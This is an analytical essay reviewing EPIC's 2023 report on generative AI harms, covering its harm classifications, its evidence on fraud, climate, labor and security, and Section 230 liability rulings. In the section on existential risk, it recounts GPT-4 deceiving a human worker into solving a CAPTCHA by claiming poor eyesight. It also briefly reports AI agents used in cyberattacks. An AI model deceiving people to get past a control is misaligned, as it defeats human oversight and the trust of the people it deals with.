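# "Generating Harms": the Electronic Privacy Information Center's 2023 report on generative AI

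## What the report is and how it sorts harms

*Generating Harms: Generative AI's Impact & Paths Forward* is a 2023 report from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington best known for its work on privacy law. It covers the harms of generative artificial intelligence, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a user's request. Nine chapters each cover one field, such as disinformation or labor, and list the harms that generative AI causes or worsens there. The report ends with 31 recommendations to lawmakers, agencies and companies.

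Eight contributors wrote the report, including Ben Winters, a lawyer who led EPIC's AI and Human Rights Project and signed the introduction. Fergusson, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2023) called the text "version 1" and gave May 15, 2023 as the cut-off for its contents, because they expected the tools and the harms to change quickly.

The report came out six months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT and a week after the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee on May 16 about how to regulate the technology. That same spring, the consumer group Public Citizen published a similar catalogue by Claypool and Hunt, *Sorry in Advance!*, which grouped the harms under democracy, consumers, inequality, workers' rights and the environment. *Sorry in Advance!* called for a pause until the government had real safeguards in place. *Generating Harms* called more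 narrowly for court orders against systems that lack safeguards.

Developers build these tools by feeding a model enormous quantities of existing material, called training data. The model learns patterns from this material and later reproduces them. Claypool and Hunt give the example of an image generator that can assemble a new cat after processing enough pictures associated with the word "cat". Much of the material comes from scraping, the automated copying of websites. Harm can come from both the collection of training data and the tool's output. A company that copies someone's photographs or writing may wrong that person even if the tool never produces anything about them, and the output can hurt people whose data the company never copied.

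### Two borrowed classifications

Fergusson and colleagues took their categories from two older schemes, whose makers did not have generative AI in mind.

The first comes from *Privacy Harms* (2022), which the law professors Citron and Solove wrote for judges. They argue that American courts throw out privacy cases because judges fail to see the injury. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court applied this requirement even where Congress had written a right to sue into a statute. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people as potential terrorists, but the Court let only those whose reports had gone to outside businesses sue over the label.

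Citron and Solove argue that privacy injuries do badly under such a test because they are often small, spread over millions of people and likely to cause damage later. So they listed the injuries and argued that the law should recognize each one. Their seven types are physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. They divide psychological harm into emotional distress, such as fear or embarrassment, and disturbance, such as a stream of unwanted calls. Autonomy harm has six subtypes: coercion, manipulation, failure to inform, thwarted expectations, lack of control, and chilling effects, where people hold back from things they are free to do.

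An earlier draft had a longer list of 14 types, which Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, set out in full. Solove explained on his blog that readers had found the draft unwieldy, with too many categories that seemed to overlap.

The second scheme is named after Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, who became known for testing facial analysis software. It has three main headings: loss of opportunity, economic loss and social stigmatization. Fergusson and colleagues cite "Gender Shades", the 2018 paper in which Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how the accuracy of commercial gender classification varied with skin type and gender, along with the project's website. The three headings also appear in a table in the *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, which she gave to a House committee in June 2019. In a footnote there, she credits an older chart from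 the Future of Privacy Forum's *Unfairness By Algorithm*, published in December 2017.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, had reviewed the literature on algorithmic discrimination and sorted the harms it found into four groups: loss of opportunity, economic loss, social detriment and loss of liberty. Buolamwini put loss of liberty under social stigmatization, which left three groups. Both versions cover automated decision-making, meaning software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat, which is rather different from a chatbot that invents facts. The think tank did not extend its chart to generative AI until 2025, in *Potential Harms and Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and Generative AI*.

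The 2017 chart also had columns for whether a harm falls on individuals or on society, and whether it is illegal or merely unfair. Buolamwini kept these columns. In the EPIC report, Fergusson and colleagues dropped them and kept the chart's headings. The column on society would have been useful in a report with chapters on disinformation and climate change.

### The nine harm types

An appendix to the report has definitions of the nine types that result:

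- Physical: bodily injury or death.
- Economic: loss of money, or of the value of something.
- Reputational: injury to a person's standing in their community, which may also cost them business.
- Psychological: anxiety, anguish, irritation and similar mental responses.
- Autonomy: restricting, undermining or steering people's choices, for instance by manipulating them or by failing to inform them.
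- Discrimination: entrenching inequality to the disadvantage of people with certain characteristics or affiliations.
- Relationship: damage to personal or professional ties, often through a loss of trust.
- Loss of opportunity: barriers to work, government benefits, housing or education that AI content or AI decisions put up.
- Social stigmatization and dignitary harm: damage to a person's dignity or sense of self, for instance through surveillance or stereotypes.

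The report merges Buolamwini's economic loss into economic harm, although its chapters still print both names side by side. The last two types bring back the overlap that Citron and Solove had removed. Fergusson and colleagues say that loss of opportunity is related to economic, reputational, discrimination and relationship harm, which are four of the other eight types.

The definition of psychological harm also makes the law sound more settled than it is. Fergusson and colleagues call these mental responses "legally cognizable", meaning that a court will accept them as an injury, and their examples include responses as mild as concern and irritation. But Citron and Solove report that courts readily accept pure emotional distress in the four classic privacy torts and tend to be skeptical of it elsewhere. They argue that courts should accept it more widely.

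The appendix's vocabulary may not suit all of its intended readers. EPIC (2023) announced the appendix as a common lexicon for readers in general, but most of its terms come from lawsuits. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025), which classifies privacy incidents based on how people live through them, cites empirical research finding that people experience privacy harms very differently from the way such legal typologies describe them.

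### The case of the law professor

The chapter on information manipulation includes an example of the harms the report labels. In April 2023, The Washington Post reported that ChatGPT had included a real law professor in a list of legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone, although no such allegation existed. Fergusson and colleagues quote the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who explains that developers train the model to produce plausible text and that true statements are a side effect. The model can therefore produce a false accusation because it reads plausibly.

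The chapter's harm list puts false information about a person under four types of harm: reputational harm, relationship harm, social stigmatization and emotional distress. The appendix definitions allow at least two more, economic harm if the professor loses paid work and loss of opportunity if an employer believes the list. The chapter on products liability (the law that holds sellers responsible for harm from defective products) also lists false information under physical harm, because it may provoke violence. One invented statement can therefore fall under seven of the nine types, even counting only harms to the professor.

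This is thorough, but the labels only name harms that might follow. The sorting doesn't depend on whether anyone who mattered to the professor saw the list, believed it or acted on it, which are among the first things a federal court would ask after *TransUnion*. The sorting is also somewhat arbitrary, since Claypool and Hunt put the same story under damage to democracy. EPIC's own appendix, in an entry headed "Defamation", misstates the false accusation as sexual assault rather than harassment.

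### Harm types by chapter

Each chapter covers background and risks, then harms, examples and interventions, except that the products liability chapter has no examples. Two shorter "spotlights" have no list of harms. One covers discrimination, and the other covers Section 230, the US law under which online services are not treated as the publisher of information that others provide.

Co-author Calli Schroeder said in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Responsible Release and Accountability for Generative AI Systems*, that the report uses the same labels in every chapter to allow a more direct comparison between fields as different as copyright and the environment. The table below uses the labels to make such a comparison. It counts a combined label such as "Autonomy/Loss of Opportunity" under both types.

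| Chapter | Phys. | Econ. | Reput. | Psych. | Auton. | Discr. | Relat. | Opport. | Stigma | Types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | | x | x | x | x | x | x | | x | 7 |
| Harassment and impersonation | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | 9 |
| Privacy | x | x | | x | x | | | x | | 5 |
| Data security | x | x | x | x | x | x | | | x | 7 |
| Intellectual property | | x | x | x | | | x | x | x | 6 |
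| Climate | x | x | | | x | | | | | 3 |
| Labor | | x | | | x | | | x | | 3 |
| Products liability | x | x | x | x | | | x | x | x | 7 |
| Market power | | x | | | x | x | | x | | 4 |
| Chapters | 5 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | |

The label for economic harm appears in all nine chapters. The discrimination label appears in four, tied with relationship harm for the fewest. Yet Winters wrote in the introduction that discrimination is woven through every issue in the report. The spotlight on discrimination also includes a prediction that marginalized communities will feel privacy violations and environmental damage most, but neither the privacy chapter nor the climate chapter has the discrimination label.

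Other gaps are just as hard to explain. The labor chapter doesn't list psychological harm, although a few lines later it describes workers who labeled disturbing text for OpenAI's benefit, one of whom called the job "torture". The privacy chapter counts using people's data without asking them as an autonomy harm, but the intellectual property chapter doesn't do the same for using artists' work without asking them. The data security chapter warns that victims of identity theft may miss out on jobs or be refused loans, but classifies this only as economic harm, even though barriers to work are the core of the "loss of opportunity" category.

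So a reader can learn very little from an empty cell. My best guess is that the drafters had different habits, but whatever the cause, the comparison Schroeder wanted does not really work. The labels are safer to use as a checklist for thinking about a single case.

Fergusson and colleagues do not rank the harms by likelihood, severity or frequency. They list an arrest after identity theft and a worldwide rise in natural disasters as physical harms, with one bullet each. There was a precedent for this, as the Future of Privacy Forum had also declined to judge which harms posed the greater risk. But the Forum was offering a chart for discussion, whereas EPIC was asking Congress and agencies to act, and an agency with a limited budget has to decide which harms to address first.

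### What recorded incidents add

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) built a classification scheme from 499 publicly reported incidents in two databases that people review by hand. For each incident, two coders recorded the kind of output, who suffered, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. The resulting scheme has 41 harms in 12 categories, and 14 kinds of failure. The law professor's case would presumably be coded as text output, an individual other than the user, reputational harm, and hallucination (a false statement that a system presents as fact).

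The cause column lists malicious use 198 times, problematic data collection 86 times and hallucination 56 times. The victim column shows that most incidents hurt people who were not using the tool, such as the subject of a deepfake, a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of someone doing or saying something they did not. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's own capabilities mostly protect its users. A more accurate image generator does not protect a woman whose classmate uses it to make a fake nude of her. EPIC's nine types would not reveal these patterns, because they classify the injury but not who caused it or how.

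Li and colleagues also have separate categories for political, cultural and environmental harm. EPIC's categories cover only injuries to persons, so its report puts the resource use of data centers under autonomy, on the grounds that other people would face shortages. The two schemes also differ in what they mean by autonomy. It was the most common category among the 499 incidents, where it largely meant impersonation, while in EPIC's chapters it more often means a lack of control or choice.

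The counts have serious limits, most of which Li and colleagues acknowledge. Sensational cases are more likely to be reported than dull ones. When it was unclear whether anyone had been harmed, the coders assumed the worst. After a chatbot persuaded a woman to put down her dog, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong. The most serious limit is that the databases record single events, so slow harms hardly appear. The resource demands of AI, for instance, came up only three times. An agency that set its priorities by these counts would drop EPIC's chapters on climate and market power simply because nobody files incident reports about gradual processes. For those subjects, a catalogue based on argument is still the better guide, even without a ranking.

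### Present harms and existential risk

The authors chose concrete harm types partly for a political reason. Winters told Hendrix that the whole idea for the report came from the attention going to abstract, future harms, while groups like EPIC had been documenting current ones for years. He feared that vague worries would lead to vague policy directed by corporations. In the introduction he called existential risks (the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) "speculative" and compared them to the film *I, Robot*.

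Like him, Claypool and Hunt set aside "more speculative threats". Li and colleagues describe a widening divide between people who stress existential risks and those who stress existing ones.

The case for EPIC's choice to focus on present harms is fairly strong, within limits. People had already lost money to cloned voices and control of their own image, and a legislature can write rules about those harms without settling questions about the distant future. Li and colleagues add that existing harms can accumulate into much larger ones, such as damage to democracy or the environment, so work on present harms also addresses long-term ones.

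The dismissal of the other side is weaker. Winters argues in part that attention is scarce, so fear of a takeover leaves less concern for fraud. The introduction contains no evidence for this empirical claim. It is at least as easy to imagine that people who start worrying about AI for one reason become more willing to regulate it for others. Li and colleagues, who clearly favor studying existing harms, still call some investment in assessing existential risks essential for long-term planning.

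Fergusson and colleagues say on the opening pages that the report covers both "documented and anticipated" harms. Many of its entries are forecasts, such as AI-written messages that scare voters away in 2024, or tools that learn from malware to write new kinds that evade detection. Winters counts robots replacing humans at work among the existential risks, while his colleagues give job replacement its own chapter.

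There was already some evidence of the other kind of danger. Claypool and Hunt, though cautious about speculation, recount what OpenAI published when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. The company warned that the model might take unprompted "power-seeking actions". It also described an episode in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, by claiming that it was not a robot but had poor eyesight. This is far from a takeover, but it is a case of a system deceiving a person to get past a control, recorded two months before EPIC's report, and it doesn't clearly fit any of the nine harm types. Claypool and Hunt saw less need to choose between the two kinds of danger because they wanted to slow deployment until a technology is proven safe, which would apply to both.

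## The evidence for each harm and how it has held up

"Generating Harms" has 184 footnotes. Most of its examples of AI harm come from press stories from early 2023. Its large figures come mostly from government agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, or from surveys by companies with a commercial interest in the subject. It also cites a few academic studies, mainly in the chapters on climate and labor.

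A typical chapter pairs a statistic on the scale of an old problem, such as phone fraud, with a story about someone who used AI for the same purpose. This evidence shows that the problem was already large and that AI can contribute to it, but not how much AI adds, which is what a lawmaker would most want to know.

### Fraud and false information

The largest loss figure in the report is $39.5 billion, the amount Americans supposedly lost to phone scams in 2022. It comes from Truecaller, which makes a caller-identification app, and covers phone scams of every kind. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 30 of that year, so generative AI tools like it could have caused very little of this loss.

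The FTC's numbers are more conservative because they include only what victims report. Fergusson and colleagues misread one of them. They say the 2.8 million fraud reports in 2021 involved $2.3 billion in losses, but that figure covers only impostor scams. The FTC's total was $5.8 billion, and it had risen to $12.5 billion by 2024. AI probably explains part of the rise, but the FTC data that the report cites sorts losses by how the scammer made contact, such as by text or phone call. It doesn't track whether AI was used, and victims often can't tell whether software wrote the message.

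The evidence on phishing (messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password) is better. The report cites Wired's account of a 2021 test in which a team at Singapore's Government Technology Agency sent phishing emails to 200 colleagues. More people clicked on the links in emails written with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, than on those in emails written by humans. This was a small test in one workplace. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues ran a similar one in 2024 with 101 participants. Fully automated emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same share as emails by human experts, while generic spam got 12%. It is therefore safer to claim that AI phishing emails work as well as an expert's than that they work better than those written by humans. Matching experts is still enough to make the threat worse, because an expert has to spend time on every email and an automated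 system does not need one.

For false information, Fergusson and colleagues cite a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which Google's chatbot Bard repeated 78 of 100 conspiracy theories without any context or disclaimer. The testers were trying to get such text, so the test measured how easily people could get falsehoods from Bard when they wanted them, not how often ordinary users received them. The CNET example is closer to normal use. The technology news site reviewed the 77 articles it had written with an AI tool and corrected 41 of them, or 53%. Some corrections were minor, but human editors were supposed to have caught the errors before publication.

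The report's most testable forecast is in the case study "Election 2024", which warned that AI-written scripts, sent by text or email or read by a cloned voice, could scare voters or keep them at home. Something very similar happened in January 2024, when a robocall using a clone of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary.

The report's forecast was less accurate about scale. Arvind Narayanan, whom the report quotes on chatbots and truth, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor reviewed 78 election deepfakes from around the world in late 2024. They found no deceptive intent in half of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The report's own precedent is consistent with this. In 2022, voters in at least five states got texts with false voting information, and Fergusson and colleagues do not suggest that AI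 was involved. The evidence against a flood of decisive fakes is good, but the evidence on targeted messages is weak, because a collection of public deepfakes would miss most private texts, which were a large part of what EPIC feared.

### Carbon: which model and how many people

According to the climate chapter, training one language model "with normal tuning and experiments" emits, on average, as much carbon as seven people do in a year. The source is Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. Their table gives 78,468 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent (a unit that includes other greenhouse gases) for the model and 11,023 pounds for an average human life over one year:

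78,468 ÷ 11,023 = 7.1

The division is correct, but the description is wrong. The system was LISA, which labels the grammar of existing sentences and does not generate text. Strubell and colleagues analyzed the logs of the whole research project, which ran 4,789 computing jobs over 172 days, using about 60 graphics processors around the clock. A single training run emitted 39 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent.

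So the figure covers the development of one system, and is neither an average nor an estimate for "normal tuning". Strubell and colleagues estimated that tuning the model for a new dataset would take 24 jobs and 2,880 hours of processor time, compared with 239,942 hours for the full project. At the same rate of emissions, that comes to about 940 pounds, or roughly one month of one person's emissions. By the table's figure for an average American, the whole project equals the annual emissions of about two people rather than seven.

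The best-known correction to this paper concerns a different row of the table and doesn't change the LISA figure. That row lists the emissions from an automated search for a better model design as 626,155 pounds, or 284 metric tons. Newspapers turned this into the claim that training an AI model emits as much as five cars do in their lifetimes. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, reported that the real search had emitted 3.2 tons, about 88 times less. Most of them worked at Google, which had run the search and had the data. The original estimate was too high because Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size designs, while the search had tested designs on a small trial task, and because Google's data center was unusually efficient.

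The seven-person figure is far too low for actual generative AI. Two years before EPIC published its report, Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tons, about as much as 110 people emit in a year. Training more recent models emits more. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, cite Meta's figure of 11,390 tons for its Llama 3 family, or about 2,300 people's annual emissions. Fergusson and colleagues therefore overstated the emissions from training an ordinary 2019 language model but greatly understated those from training the products they were writing about.

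### Water: the bottle per conversation

The chapter also quotes a Gizmodo article that compares an average exchange with ChatGPT to pouring a large bottle of fresh water on the ground. The original study, *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), estimated that a conversation of roughly 20 to 50 questions and answers uses half a liter of water, which is 10 to 25 milliliters per answer. A reader who takes "exchange" to mean one question and one answer will overestimate the water use by a factor of 20 to 50.

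Li, Yang and colleagues had no data from OpenAI, so they multiplied the energy of one answer by the water that each kilowatt-hour requires. Power plants use water to generate electricity, and data centers evaporate more of it to cool their servers. With an assumed 0.00396 kilowatt-hours per answer, a factor of 1.2 for the data center's overhead, 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour at the power plant and 0.5 to 5 liters for cooling, the calculation is:

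0.00396 × (1.2 × 1.8 + 0.5) = 0.011 liters

0.00396 × (1.2 × 1.8 + 5) = 0.028 liters

The energy assumption of about 4 watt-hours per answer came from someone else's estimate. A similar number, 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT request, was widely repeated in those years. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a remark by Alphabet's chairman, who had no connection to OpenAI, combined with a 2009 Google blog post. Of 100 news articles they checked, 53 repeated that number or the related claim that a request uses ten times the energy of a Google search.

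Companies began to publish their own figures in 2025. Google's are the best documented. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) gives 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt in the Gemini app, including energy used by idle machines and data center overhead. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave 0.34 watt-hours for the average ChatGPT query, as quoted on the developer Simon Willison's blog. The United Nations University's *A Data-Driven Look at AI's Growing Environmental Footprint* adds water figures for OpenAI and the French company Mistral, and notes that OpenAI did not disclose its method.

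| Estimate | Unit | Energy | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023 | One answer | 4 Wh | 10–25 ml |
| Google, 2025 | Median text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 ml |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Average query | 0.34 Wh | 0.3 ml |
| Mistral | One page of text | – | 50 ml |

The companies' own water figures differ by a factor of almost 200, probably in large part because the companies count different things. Google counts only the water used for cooling, as *Expert Assessment* (2025) points out. Generating the electricity also uses water, which Li, Yang and colleagues put at 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour in 2023 and later revised to 3.14 liters. Including it brings the total for a Gemini prompt to between 0.7 and 1 milliliter, so a half-liter bottle would be enough for 500 to 700 prompts.

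Li, Yang and colleagues have not withdrawn their estimate. In the revision they call it conservative and cite tests in which models smaller than GPT-3 used 10 watt-hours per request. Both figures could be right, because Google measured a newer and heavily optimized system. Google also reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025.

"Generating Harms" also errs in the opposite direction, by understating the water used to train GPT-3. It quotes 700,000 liters, which covers only cooling in Microsoft's US data centers. The total in the study it quotes, including water used to generate electricity, is 3.5 million liters.

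### How small prompts add up to a large total

Data centers of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that Enlit World reported in April 2026. In November, according to Asianet Newsable, the agency projected that data centers would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the growth.

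Chat accounts for very little of this. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of AI energy estimates, calculates that one billion messages a day, at 0.34 watt-hours each, need about 14 megawatts of continuous power. That is 0.12 terawatt-hours a year, or less than a thirtieth of one percent of the 2025 total.

Much of that total has nothing to do with AI, since data centers also store files, stream video and run company software. Within AI, one request no longer always means one call to a model. An agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, may make hundreds of calls. *TokWatt*'s example of a user's day includes 23 answers, a long document, two images and one agent task, and the agent task uses 85% of the 176 watt-hours. The range is wide, from 70 to 444 watt-hours, partly because no provider discloses how much energy it takes to reread stored text. If a billion people each delegated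 ten such tasks a day, the tasks would draw about 63 gigawatts, close to the projected average for all the world's data centers in 2026.

Some people already work this way. One heavy user of the coding agent Claude Code estimated that his daily use took as much energy as 4,400 typical queries, or about one dishwasher run. Willison relayed the estimate in January 2026.

Training accounts for less of a model's energy use than the EPIC chapter's main example suggests. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) attributes up to 90% of a model's lifetime energy use to answering requests. Fergusson and colleagues predicted that AI's resource use was unlikely to improve much, because companies pursue accuracy regardless of the resources it takes. Their concern about total resource use was justified, but they were wrong about the amount used per prompt, which companies have every reason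 to cut.

### Labor: exposure and actual losses

The labor chapter is the most careful of the nine. Fergusson and colleagues say several times that it is too early to judge the effect on jobs, but they also give large numbers that a reader could easily mistake for predicted job losses.

*GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by OpenAI researchers and colleagues, found that 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and 19% at least half. People and GPT-4 rated a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. A lawyer who can draft contracts twice as fast is exposed by this definition, whether she then loses her job, takes on more clients or goes home earlier. The Goldman Sachs report's figure of 300 million jobs also measures exposure. In that report, the bank expected AI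 to replace only about 7% of US workers and to assist most of the others.

ResumeBuilder.com, which sells help with job applications, does claim to have measured job losses in a survey. Half of the companies surveyed used ChatGPT, and 48% of those, or about a quarter of all the companies, said they had replaced workers with it. Fergusson and colleagues report the 48% as a share of all the companies, which would mean that almost every company using ChatGPT had replaced someone within months of its release. Even the correct share is doubtful, since it rests on managers' answers to an online poll.

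The chapter's best evidence is about harm that had already happened to people who help build the tools. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that ChatGPT would produce less of this material. Time had seen internal documents and payslips. Sama ended the contract eight months early.

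More than three years later, job losses are easier to look for. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people whom employers normally lay off or dismiss each month. The count depends on companies' own explanations. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may not disclose that AI was a reason.

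Layoff counts also miss people who were never hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for this effect in payroll records for *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. The decline appeared mainly where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. This supports the central distinction in EPIC's chapter between automation and "augmentation", although other causes, such as the end of the technology hiring boom, are hard to rule out completely. So far the harm looks real but narrow, affecting far fewer than 300 million jobs.

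### Personal data and security

The privacy chapter states, without a footnote, that photos from private medical records turned up in LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image generators. The claim is true, as an artist found photos there that her doctor had taken of her face. LAION-5B contains links and captions, not images, so someone else had already let the photos onto the open web. But the dataset made them much easier for developers to copy, and removing a link doesn't change a model already trained on the picture.

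"Generating Harms" calls the ChatGPT breach of March 2023 "massive", but it was fairly ordinary. According to OpenAI, a software bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed payment details, such as names and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. In a separate case, Samsung employees pasted confidential material into ChatGPT, and the company banned such tools because it could not get the data back from outside servers. The report gives no evidence that any outsider saw the material. Both cases show that people give chatbots valuable information, but neither led to any known large harm.

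The report's discussion of malware has dated quickly, as its authors expected. "Generating Harms" states that chatbots "cannot (yet)" develop novel malware from scratch, and its main concern is that novices will adapt existing code. A footnote in the data security chapter quotes a New York University computer scientist who predicted more specifically that a model would be able to write code for real software vulnerabilities within a couple of years.

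He was about right. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, so the danger no longer requires a human hacker. AI has also sped up the discovery of flaws. Clubic reported in November 2026 that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. It also reported that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, which means the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too.

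### Slips in the text

Three smaller errors do little damage. The chapter on market power lists "LAION B-5" among large models, although the privacy chapter correctly treats it as a dataset. The market power chapter also dates Stanford's term for such models, "foundation model", to early 2022 and argues that the term served to make them look like unquestionable scientific progress. Stanford researchers had introduced it in August 2021, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. The date hardly matters, but the mention of risks in the title somewhat weakens the argument about motive. Finally, a footnote for a warning by Europol, the EU's police agency, leads to an article about computer-generated hoax emergency calls. Europol did publish such a warning in March 2023, so the claim stands, but readers cannot check it from the footnote.

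A more serious problem is in the appendix, which states without a source that ChatGPT encouraged someone to commit suicide. The case in the news that spring concerned a Belgian man who had been talking to a chatbot on the app Chai, which OpenAI did not make. If the line refers to this case, the report blamed the wrong company's product for his death.

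## Who can be held liable: the report's legal arguments

A family that blames a chatbot for a death needs a legal claim against the company and a court willing to hear it. American courts had decided almost nothing about chatbots by May 2023, so Fergusson and colleagues argued from older cases about websites, phone apps and photographs. Later rulings suggest that they were mostly right about immunity but gave too little attention to what a plaintiff must prove if the company is not immune.

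### Section 230

Under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, a person can sue a neighbor who posts a lie about them on Facebook, but generally can't sue Facebook. A service loses this protection if it is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating the content. Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot company therefore depends largely on whether the company helped create the chatbot's output.

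Fergusson and colleagues begin by noting that courts decide immunity claim by claim, so a company may be immune from one claim in a lawsuit but not another. Some claims concern the company's own duties, regardless of who wrote the content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), three young men had died in a high-speed crash shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the parents sue over the filter's design because Snap's duty to make a safe product did not depend on what users posted.

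Fergusson and colleagues expected this reasoning to expose AI companies to similar claims. It didn't help the plaintiff in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), who had met adult abusers through a dating app at 15. The same court blocked the plaintiff's design claims because they depended on the app's role in connecting users. That limit matters less for chatbots, since no other user writes a chatbot's messages.

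Fergusson and colleagues argue that when a tool invents a falsehood, as in the law professor's case, the company is the source and "will not get Section 230 protection". They state this confidently, although no court had yet ruled on it.

Prompts complicate liability because the company can reply that the user asked for the harmful text. Courts then ask whether the service "materially contributed" to what makes the content unlawful. In 2008, the Ninth Circuit held that Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates, had helped to develop allegedly discriminatory content because it made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. The Fourth Circuit also refused immunity in *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), where the plaintiffs said that a background-check company had turned court records into misleading summaries.

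The test seems to favor the victim in deepfake cases. A holiday photo is harmless and a typed request is rarely enough for a lawsuit, but the tool turns them into something the victim can sue over. If a user types a defamatory sentence and asks the tool to repeat it, the tool adds nothing, and Fergusson and colleagues accept that the company may keep its protection.

Their argument about scraping is weaker. Section 230 covers information "provided by" someone else. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a mailing-list editor had posted a private email, and the Ninth Circuit asked whether a reasonable person in the editor's position would think the sender had provided it for publication online. Fergusson and colleagues infer that people may not have "provided" anything to a company that scrapes their websites. But those people did publish their text online, unlike the sender of the email. Courts have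 also protected search engines, which copy pages without first getting permission. Fergusson and colleagues reply that site owners can keep Google out but have no effective way to block AI companies. Three months after the report, OpenAI published instructions for blocking its crawler, although companies can choose to ignore such blocks.

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the tech-industry group Chamber of Progress, argued the opposite on the website Techdirt in March 2023. She said that a chatbot's output derives from what users type and what third parties wrote, which makes the tool more like a search engine than an author. Her best precedent is probably *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), which Fergusson and colleagues cite only in a footnote. Google's software had shortened a page of legal listings so that a man's name appeared right after "indecency with a child", words from a different case.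 The Sixth Circuit still gave Google immunity.

That ruling is hard to extend to an invented accusation, because every word in Google's snippet came from the original page. Reason reported that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks the law does not protect chatbot makers.

The ruling most relevant to EPIC's argument is *Bouck v. Meta*, from March 2026. Investors who had lost money on a Chinese penny stock said that Meta's AI advertising tool had written some of the false promises in the scammers' ads. The judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, reasoning that the scammers supplied the inspiration but the language was "still the creation of Meta" (quoted in Eric Goldman, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, 2026). The ruling goes further than EPIC's argument, which assumed harmless inputs, because these scammers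 had entered a pitch for a fraud.

On the same day, the same judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread similar ads. The law firm Crowell & Moring also cites *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a 2024 ruling that a site keeps its immunity when it uses generative AI to moderate posts. So a site does not lose immunity just by using AI, but it may if it uses AI to write the content.

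The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway. In June the judge reasoned that if Meta had made false statements that led people to buy shares, the case was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. Another judge applied the same reasoning to two related cases in July.

A commentary in the Daily Journal found no court that had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI output. Character.AI did not raise Section 230 as a defense in the best-known case against it, according to a commentator who spoke to Fortune (2025). In August 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel dismissed Meta's immediate appeals from rulings denying it immunity, in an opinion by Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2026) in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. A company denied immunity may therefore have to defend the whole case before an appeals court considers its Section 230 argument.

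*Walters v. OpenAI* is the case most like the law professor's. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint, and the summary falsely said the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on grounds unrelated to Section 230. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) stresses that OpenAI warned users about errors and that the journalist admitted he had not believed the summary. The judge also found no fault on OpenAI's part and no damage to Walters.

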